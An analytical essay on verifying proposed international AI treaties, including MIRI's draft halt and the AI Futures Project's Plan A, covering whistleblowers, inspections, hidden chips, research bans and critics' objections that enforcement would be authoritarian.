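Ordinary whistleblower programs depend on a government that wants to hear the report. Wasil and colleagues cite the $83 million that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded to three people who exposed how the bank Merrill Lynch misused customers' money. An engineer who reports a secret government project lacks that support, and the state may be watching their home and reading their messages, so even an encrypted website may not be safe.

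Baker and colleagues therefore suggest meeting in person, under rules that hide who has reported something.

1. The verifier secures an office near the laboratory, and the employer must regularly send the relevant staff there. A visit by itself then arouses no suspicion.
2. All visits last the same time, whether or not the person has anything to report.
3. The employee reads what the employer has declared about their work on a computer whose screen neither side's representative can see.
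4. In a private conversation, the employee can tell the verifier whether the declaration is false, but may not hand over models, code or data.
5. The verifier pays a reward only if it can confirm the report independently, which discourages false accusations.

The employer might leave the people who know about a violation off the list of relevant staff. The verifier could search publications and social media for names missing from the list, and colleagues might point out who was left off. Hiding a source's identity is harder once the verifier acts on what the source said. If only five people knew about a hidden cluster and inspectors go straight to it, the state can narrow its suspects to those five.

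At that point the whistleblower may need to leave the country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, provide safe travel documents and forbid retaliation. A 1949 American law offers some precedent, since it let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. But asylum helps only people who can get out, and a government already breaking the treaty might also ignore its ban on retaliation. No proposal solves this problem for whistleblowers whose families are still within the government's reach.

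The draft's provisions for interviews are also less careful. They would let a researcher's own government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

### Watching people instead of machines

Verification was meant to let authorities watch machines and leave people alone. The three human layers depart from that aim to different degrees. In a whistleblower program, employees decide what to report, and they report only on their work. Interviews leave them less choice, but Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list. They also decline to recommend research on better lie detectors because governments could abuse the technology, even though it would make interviews more reliable.

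Intelligence gathering is the hardest method to reconcile with the promise of privacy, because it is secret and nobody outside can check how far it goes. Baker and colleagues reply that states already spy on one another, and they would leave this work to national intelligence agencies instead of giving an international body the power to do it. The IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. Still, a treaty would give them a new reason to watch AI researchers, and perhaps the people those researchers talk to.

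Scher and colleagues go much further, because their treaty would ban some research as well as large training runs. Governments would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organizations. Publishing or teaching prohibited research would be illegal. This comes close to the control over ideas that Barnett warned about.

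How close monitoring comes to authoritarian enforcement depends on how many people governments would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and that millions or tens of millions know the basics. Tracking the 5,000 would resemble the security checks on nuclear-weapons scientists, while tracking the 70,000 would mean watching much of a profession. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach to AI, and governments that watched only the 5,000 could miss them.

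The surveillance claim is much stronger against a ban on research than against inspections of data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course creates more. They also mention a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they had less reason to sell what they knew.

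### How soon, and how intrusive

Inspections are probably the verification method that could be used soonest. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, judges that visits to count chips, check for tampering and set up cameras could begin almost immediately with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls inspections "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites a study of AI auditing which found that the most demanding level, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of chips, is not yet feasible.

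Wasil and colleagues are a little more cautious. They think the expertise for data-center inspections exists, but that governments still have to work out what standards to require. The estimates are compatible if the first inspectors only count, seal and film, because finding out what the chips compute will take longer. Whistleblower programs could start just as soon, since governments already run them and they need no new technology. Nuclear sites routinely use seals and cameras, but a system for rival states to inspect each other's AI data centers exists only as a design.

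Inspections may not be the most intrusive method. Wasil and colleagues call data-center visits invasive, but they worry more about proprietary algorithms when inspectors visit AI developers and review code. For ordinary people, intelligence gathering is more intrusive than inspection, because an intelligence agency might read their messages, while an inspector counting chips learns nothing about them.

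How many people inspections affect also depends on how small a site inspectors may enter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would keep inspectors away from nearly everyone outside a few big companies and government agencies. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would still exempt almost every private individual but could bring inspectors into universities and small businesses.

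## Hidden chips and cheaper training

Location pings, attestation, proofs and network taps work only on chips that the verifier already knows about, so they can't find a data center that its owner never declared. To find one, investigators have to search places and question people that aren't listed in any register, and the smaller the data center, the more places it could be. The authoritarian-enforcement objection is strongest here, because encryption can hide what a known chip is computing but doesn't limit how widely investigators must search for undeclared chips.

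Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention has gone to the first task. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail as dangerous training needs less hardware. Inspectors who are unsure about a known data center can have its power cut, but they cannot do this to a building they don't know about.

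### The smallest site that outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents if they aren't actively concealed. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and sheds its heat through cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them on a 2,000-square-meter building looks unusual from above. The main evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size.

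Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure is uncertain because it rests on this one open study. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. In MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly guess that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy enough to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

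A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes nobody is concealing anything. A government with nothing to hide would normally declare its data centers, so the estimate describes the easy case. If a state is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their LessWrong summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, says that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A commenter replied by quoting the paper's warning about concealment.

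Sales records put a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Many of those presumably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But a million is still a lot, given that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

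The number of sites to search grows quickly below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100-equivalents. A cold store or a telephone exchange might also use 0.1 megawatts around the clock, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size. Investigators who relied on electricity records to find every cluster of 100 chips would have to go through all of them. These customers are businesses, not homes, but checking them all would be very different from inspecting a few hundred conspicuous buildings.

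### When the requirement falls

Training gets cheaper because researchers find better algorithms. If a dangerous training run needs N₀ H100-equivalents today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

N = N₀ / r^t

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests a starting point. It argues that states could probably detect every relevant data center as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. Starting from 100,000, the time until the requirement passes below a smaller size is:

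| Yearly fall in the requirement | Below 10,000 | Below 1,000 | Below 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |

Only the first rate is a published estimate. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated how fast language-model training has become more efficient. The other two rates are assumptions that show how little time faster progress would leave.

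Progress also comes in jumps. By the same study's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A second invention like that would take the requirement from 100,000 to about 14,000 at once. A reply in the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* objects that sudden breakthroughs that need far less computation than the leading models have been rare. If so, one is unlikely in any given year, but more likely over the decades a treaty is meant to last.

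The example leaves out two things that would shorten these times. First, a smaller site can do the same training run more slowly, so 10,000 H100-equivalents could do in 30 months what 100,000 do in three. Second, the detection estimate depends on electricity use. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, the smallest detectable site, at 10 megawatts, can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

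If the treaty kept new chips out of hidden sites, the old ones would gradually fail, and the sites would take longer to meet the falling requirement for training. Suppose a site began with 10,000 chips and lost a fifth of them each year. If the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, the site would meet it after 2.6 years instead of 2.1. A treaty might also slow algorithmic progress, since it would stop large experiments and could restrict research. If the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the site would take 5.7 years to meet it, even without chip failures. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such restrictions would achieve, though how long a treaty could work depends on it.

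### Lower limits, monitored sites and fewer new chips

MIRI's draft sets its limits low to leave room for better algorithms. Its strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP is slightly less than developers used to train several models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Further training above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal for models that existed when the treaty began.

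Satellites alone could not police these limits, because they might well miss a cluster of a thousand H100s, which can reach the strict threshold in a month. The draft therefore relies on each government to find the smaller clusters at home by requiring owners to report them, checking sales records, interviewing technicians who build data centers and sending the police where something looks wrong. These ordinary powers should work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but they do little when the government itself is hiding chips. Scher and colleagues recognize this, so they also rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections for that case.

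Because any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a monitored site, investigators who find one elsewhere after the legal chips have moved don't need to know what it was computing. Its location is already a violation. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They also say that finding clusters this small would be challenging, and that the limit might have to drop to 8.

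The limit would probably have to drop much further. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the size of cluster that governments must monitor also shrinks threefold a year. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to one in two and a half years and to about a fifteenth of one in five, which is within reach of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues do not want to lower the limit that far. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

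Limits on new hardware affect far fewer people. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap total production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years, though the list of factories will get longer as China's domestic industry grows. These controls are the best protection against a growing hidden stock, but they do not address chips that were already missing when the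 treaty began.

How much those missing chips matter depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. The main alternative to MIRI's halt is Plan A, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040*. The United States and China would let AI advance slowly and in the open, but delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the argument for Plan A is that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. One percent of 20 million chips is still 200,000. But a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the forecasters as giving a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win in their scenario.

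Under a halt, a hidden project has no competitors to keep up with, so Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Plan A can tolerate some unmonitored chips as long as they stay a small share of the total. The halt is the stricter agreement and therefore needs a more thorough search.

### Phones and laptops

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer devices out of their analysis. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander's reply to critics of Plan A, cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world today, linked together. Small chips have little memory and slow connections, so linking many of them achieves much less than their combined speed suggests. The largest decentralized training run so far reached about 0.1 percent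 of the scale of a frontier model, and it used proper AI chips in different places. Alexander can just about imagine a government enlisting enough phones and computers to train a frontier model, but not in secret.

Plan A would use one or both of two fallback measures if the world were on course to make about twice as much consumer hardware as it does now. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Under the first measure, cap-and-trade, a government would issue a fixed number of permits for manufacturers to buy and sell, which works like a tax on each device. Under the second, manufacturers would redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Neither measure would require people to get a license for a laptop or let anyone inspect what is on it.

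This answers the surveillance claim well, because a tax collected at the factory involves no watching. It has two weaknesses. First, Alexander's trigger depends on how many devices exist and ignores how much more each can do with better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in five years a model as capable as today's best would need only 0.02 to 0.04 percent of today's devices. Such a model may no longer be the dangerous one by then, but the margin is much thinner than it appears from the 5 to 10 percent figure. Second, the redesigned chip is only an idea. It would have to block AI training but still run games, and Shavit found that firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing.

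### What it would take to police research

MIRI's draft tries to slow the fall in the hardware needed for training by restricting four kinds of research: training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, methods for training outside monitored sites, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

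Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but they argue that chips and algorithms can substitute for each other, so a treaty that limits only chips will eventually fail. They also worry about approaches to AI that need so little hardware that limits on chips would not catch them. As precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

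Suppose a student owns one server with eight H100s. The draft lets her train a small model on it without telling anyone. If she uses the same server to test a method that would make general-purpose AI ten times cheaper to train, she is probably breaking the law. Both jobs use the same chips and electricity and differ only in their code, so telling them apart requires reading the code or hearing about it from someone who has.

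Large training runs could at least conceivably be verified while protecting secrets. Under the draft, inspectors would review all the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and confirm that it uses only techniques on an approved list. They could do this in an isolated audit room that releases only a verdict, or accept a zero-knowledge proof if producing one ever took little enough computation.

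The student's server could attest that it had run only approved programs, and her code would stay confidential, but an authority would then be deciding what she may run on her own machine. None of the technical tools work on research that happens in conversation, on a whiteboard or in a draft paper. An authority could police that research only through interviews, informers, employment records and control over publishing.

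MIRI replies that a ban doesn't have to catch everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that most people do not want to break the law, that making it illegal to publish research on cheaper training would deter almost all scientists, and that the rest would have to work without funding or colleagues. This is plausible, and enforcing a rule only on employers and journals would require far less surveillance than enforcing it on every computer. But the rule would still be censorship. The essay suggests requiring a government license for publication, as for some exports, and the applicants would be academics and programmers who had never used a large data center.

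Scher and colleagues think governments could abuse parts of the plan, including the centralizing of AI hardware, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They judge the present course to be worse because, if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps irreversibly. This risk of concentrated power will seem much smaller to anyone who doubts that such a system is coming or that its makers could control it, while the restrictions on research would be certain and would begin at once.

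The draft treaty's safeguards are also weaker than they look. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency, but in an emergency the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change which research is restricted. The change would last 30 days, or become permanent with the Executive Council's approval. The United States or China could veto an extension, but neither has an obvious reason to do so on behalf of the other's scientists.

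### How long monitoring could last

In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No." They think researchers would probably find much cheaper training methods eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. Humanity might in theory stay at its present level of technology for good, but they guess that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities," and they would oppose it even if it didn't. MIRI therefore comes close to agreeing with Barnett about a permanent ban.

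They disagree with him about a temporary one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question of how to stop everyone without putting spyware on every computer on its website: "By acting soon." While dangerous training still takes enormous data centers, governments can watch those and leave everybody else alone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concedes that plans which start later would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail. Part of the reason is that a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than controlling training.

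But "soon" only describes when monitoring would start, and MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. The requirement in the example would stay above 10,000 H100-equivalents for 20 years only if it fell by no more than about 11 percent a year. If algorithms improve threefold each year, it falls by 67 percent a year. The treaty would therefore have to stop nearly all progress in algorithms. A long halt that spares ordinary computers depends on the research ban working extremely well, and the ban is the part of the treaty with the fewest protections for the people it covers.

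MIRI's plan for eventually ending the restrictions is to make people smarter in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology could raise human intelligence enough for future researchers to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. The draft treaty suggests more conventional conditions for lifting them, such as a field of safety research with years of success and a single, internationally monitored AI project. Neither approach sets a date, so a government that signed could not tell its scientists how long the ban on their work would last.

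## How critics received the proposals

The 2023 dispute resumed in July 2026, this time over Plan A, the milder alternative to MIRI's proposed halt. The AI Futures Project called Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Critics now had a detailed set of rules to criticize, but most attacked the plan as a whole and few discussed particular verification tools.

### Plan A's chip rules and the charge of dystopia

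Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, listed its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centers that house the chips also register, and must show inspectors that they are very secure against cyberattack.
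- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.
- Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips lets either the United States or China halt their work.

Several people, whom Alexander doesn't name, called such rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon." In reply, he distinguished a rule's direct burdens from the harm done in enforcing it. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. He thinks the chip rules are closer to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies must register, admit inspectors and prove they are secure. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs $14 and most other people never notice the system. Chip factories should be easier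 to regulate, because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies.

Alexander estimates that the rules would move AI chips from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying they are to work in. This is a rough figure. His own guess was from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th, and the estimate from the AI model Claude Fable was from the 60th to the 97th. Alexander expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year, so two months of progress would cancel a 5 percent rise.

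The comparison with medicines is persuasive about scale but less reassuring about privacy. A pharmacy that sells Xanax must record the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read, so that system monitors patients, whereas Plan A's rules would register companies. The percentile measures only the burden on an industry, and an agency can gain a lot of power without creating much paperwork.

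Alexander answers the surveillance claim mainly by arguing that governments would regulate a small number of large things. He treats the cryptographic halt as a later goal and would accept cruder kill switches until it is ready. His answer therefore hardly depends on cryptography and would still hold if most privacy-preserving technology failed. Such a failure might still undo the agreement between Washington and Beijing, because each would have to check the other without exposing its own secrets.

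Alexander also accuses the critics of inconsistency. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules that require chip makers to identify their customers, check that those customers identify theirs, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. As far as he knows, none of Plan A's critics had objected to these rules. That is a fair point against anyone who regards all chip regulation as tyranny, but some of his readers answered that they hated existing surveillance and did not want more.

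### Surveillance of what people ask AI

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* offered the most detailed criticism of the plan's mechanisms, and it raised more concern about data centers than about homes. Under Plan A, nearly all AI would run where governments could read the traffic as plain text through optical taps. According to the essay, people will by then use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read this traffic could follow almost everything that mattered. The essay compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

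Plan A promises some consumers "zero data retention," meaning that the AI company stores neither their questions nor the answers. According to the essay, the plan would cap services that fully keep this promise at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, services with a probabilistic version at 100 million, and services with no such promise at 100 billion. If all three reached their caps, about 0.1 percent of the computing power would be covered by any version of the promise, and only a millionth by the full one. The promise would also be easy to drop. The plan has elaborate ways to stop a country from leaving the agreement but, according to the essay, few that would stop a government from abandoning privacy.

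Plan A would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines, which makes them the main alternative to the monitored data centers. Alexander concedes that this would be a real loss of freedom, but says it has nothing to do with surveillance because companies would stop making the models and nobody would search computers for them. The ban would work that way, but it would still push people who wanted the newest models into the monitored data centers. The critic compares open-weight models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because they can switch to it and because those who do use it don't stand out.

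Other readers pointed out that the American government can already force AI companies to hand over conversations. One commenter replied that the government must currently give a company a reason, even a false one, whereas taps would give it direct access. The distinction also matters for Cankaya's gateway, which would leave the readable text within reach of the company's own government.

One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project answered that surveillance would probably be worse if AI developed faster and less openly. The author granted that the two governments could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought this was equally true of the alternatives. The author also wrote that the plan "would still work OK" without the open-weights ban and with far more zero-retention computing. This is the clearest concession to the critics in the dispute, although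 it appeared in a comment thread and not in a revised plan. The discussion also included an acknowledgment that dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, and a hope that better defenses would prevent the worst outcomes.

### Spread to home computers and research

Alexander had assured readers that nobody would need a license for a laptop, but some commenters were more worried about powerful machines at home. One had built a computer cheaply from old server parts and expected today's data-center hardware to reach hobbyists in the same way. This reader especially feared the plan's fallback, redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, because it would let someone else decide what an owner's computer may do. Others doubted that such a chip was possible, since graphics and AI use much the same arithmetic.

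The best of these replies was that if the rules apply above some threshold, manufacturers will design the most useful chip that falls just below it. Developers will then train AI on that chip, and regulators will have to extend the rules. Defenders of the plan answered that AI chips differ measurably from gaming cards, and that having to use gaming cards would make training about ten times as expensive. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that tenfold margin would disappear in a little over two years. The reader with the home server would accept rules only if they never reached a machine that runs from an ordinary household socket, and cheaper training makes that hard to promise.

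MIRI again argues for acting early. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a ban adopted today "would not need to be particularly invasive." It acknowledges, however, that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. The essay also notes that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that MIRI's proposed ban would bind governments as well as companies. A related MIRI paper, *The Closing Window* (2026), analyzes developments that could make AI harder to restrain later.

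The claim that privacy-preserving verification answers the charge of authoritarian enforcement is reasonable for chips, but not for the research ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A scientist would find that ban invasive even if no one ever inspected her computer.

Joe Carlsmith treats chips and research separately in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. He finds the oversight of computing somewhat scary already, and says that making sure nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would take "much scarier" surveillance, even if AI helped to preserve privacy.

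Using the same study of algorithmic progress as Scher and colleagues, Carlsmith calculates that a rogue project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, though progress would probably slow during a pause. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding dangerous AI back for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts it could do so for decades. He therefore accepts much of Barnett's argument about a long pause but still supports serious work on a shorter one.

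Some critics also thought Plan A was too permissive. It would require AI companies to publish their research, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might then discover and publish a method that needs only modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech are generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to a harsher version if it had enough political support and there were a way to reduce the harm. People who fear that the rules would grow can fairly cite this exchange, because the commenter wanted to control ideas on the grounds that controlling chips was not enough.

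### Abuse by whoever holds the switch

The shared halt drew criticism because it would let either government cripple both economies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before a government resorts to a halt. When the two governments disagree about a risky training method in the scenario, the American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The essay also argues that a dangerous advance in AI gives no signal as clear as a nuclear missile launch on radar. A government might therefore halt everyone's chips because it expected its own economy to suffer less. The plan's defenders invited better proposals and said that even an unstructured agreement would be better than the present situation.

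Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a more favorable view of the halt. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Buterin argues that a pause button that stops all computing worldwide gives its holders less power than one that lets them shut off people they dislike and exempt themselves. Licenses for individual chips would be the second kind.

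Supporters of Plan A also argue that unregulated AI could concentrate power even more, by leaving one company or government far ahead of the rest. They predict that under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less confident, and warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the rule that companies must share their research.

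A commenter on LessWrong argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power, there is a similar one in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would have reason to choose the second plan. Verification offers little protection, since the people checking compliance would work for those governments. The argument is probably too broad, because governments have often accepted constitutional limits on themselves, but it explains why a promise written into Plan A would not satisfy many critics.

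Another reader imagined the agents who now hunt for illegal immigrants being sent after illegal data centers, with a bigger budget and little concern for mistakes. Someone replied that agents at a data center could close the building and send everyone home, whereas immigration officers have to detain people.

Concentrated power is also one of Carlsmith's main worries. He is less concerned about domestic regulators, because an agency can certify that an aircraft is safe without building aircraft. Rival states have no neutral body to play that role. He is most worried about plans in which one country or coalition uses AI to gain military dominance and then imposes the limits on everyone else, even if that coalition is democratic.

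### Secrets, and whether rivals would sign

On June 4, 2026, a month before Plan A appeared, Anthropic revived the idea of a pause. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI development, and promised research on the systems this would require. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a digital policy research group, replied that exploring verification "might be helpful" but would not remove the main obstacle. The group had once tried to promote a neutral international organization for identifying who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that knowing what to build was easier than getting rival states to commit to it, especially if they had to share data or might lose an advantage.

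The reply also quotes an article that the Internet Governance Project published nearly a year and a half earlier. The article argues that states would not want to open their advanced software and hardware to inspection, and that nobody could force a powerful government to comply even if others caught it cheating. It adds that a pause, if it did work, would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide."

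The criticism about surveillance repeats the 2023 objection and does not address designs that limit checks to AI chips or large data centers. The criticism about inspection is that it would expose secrets, a problem most of those designs were built to address. The argument about commitment is much stronger, because no device can make a government sign a treaty.

Verification could still change what a government risks by signing. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and if both go slowly it is 10 percent. Let winning outright be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world in which neither side wins s. If the rival holds back, racing ahead is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × s, so holding back is better whenever

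s > 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

A government in that position would keep to a pause as long as it believed its rival was doing the same, and good verification could give it that confidence. But if it thought the risk of extinction was 5 percent whatever anyone did, it would keep to the pause only if s exceeded 1, meaning that it preferred sharing the world to winning. Such a government would race even if verification were perfect. The Internet Governance Project's objection is therefore strongest where leaders do not believe in the danger.

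Carlsmith also raises a less-discussed form of the secrets claim. Under any agreement that eventually lets AI advance, somebody has to decide whether the next system is safe enough to build. A company could submit its evidence to a domestic regulator that keeps it confidential. But an international body would probably employ both Chinese and American experts, and Washington would assume that anything they read had reached Beijing. Proving a model's test score in zero knowledge would help only a little, because the case for its safety might also depend on how the developer trained it. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation might get around this, but he has no worked-out solution. A complete halt avoids the problem while it lasts, because there are no new systems to approve.

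### Disagreement about the danger itself

Many critics would have rejected Plan A even if its verification worked perfectly. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whose posts appear in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, listed the plan's main restrictions before judging them. He accepted that its authors meant to prevent authoritarianism, but he called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" and thought its proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI was improving very rapidly, that people could lose control of it and that it might plausibly act against them, none of which concerns verification.

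Others in Mowshowitz's collection engaged less with the details. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok read Plan A as another call to pause while people worked out what to do. He wrote that society should not sacrifice property rights or give new institutions so much power without a very clear picture of the risks and solutions. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's defenders, replied that the plan recommends quickly developing AI as capable as top human experts before any pause. Tabarrok answered that its first recommendation was still to buy time. In the posts Mowshowitz quotes, Tabarrok repeats the abuse claim without discussing how anyone would check the chips.

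Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thought people's reactions depended mostly on whether they were more afraid of AI, companies or governments. Mowshowitz thought expectations about superintelligence explained more of the dispute, since the people who equate controls on computing with dictatorship mostly do not expect it soon. Buterin also saw its timing as the central disagreement, but was unsure which side was right. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an exceptionally severe pandemic. One of Alexander's readers, who doubts that superintelligence is near, independently promised to support some international limits if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 percent or unemployment above 20 percent.

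No verification design appears to have led a prominent critic to publicly withdraw the objection that enforcement would be authoritarian. The recorded shifts are smaller. Buterin gave Plan A credit for specific safeguards and remained open to a slowdown, as he had been before. One of the plan's authors offered to drop its open-weights ban.

### Support for research, and silence on readiness

Research on verification has attracted support from people who don't want a pause. IFP doubts that deliberately pacing AI is clearly worthwhile, yet *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends developing verification technology faster so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements. It also recommends extending America's lead over China, so Beijing might reasonably wonder whether the technology was meant to support an agreement between equals or to preserve that lead.

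The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do. It says governments could use computing hardware to "monitor, regulate, and control" the development and use of advanced AI. A critic could quote this as evidence for the claim that verification could be abused. The brief supports further work on the idea, but it does not represent the position of the US or Chinese government.

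Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have published an assessment of whether these tools are ready to verify a treaty. US interest in location checks came from export control, and China's best-known statement on such hardware was its demand that Nvidia explain possible backdoors. The major digital-rights organizations also seem not to have examined the designs in detail, although they have long experience of how governments use access to private messages. Most of the public argument about privacy has therefore been among bloggers, AI researchers and their readers.
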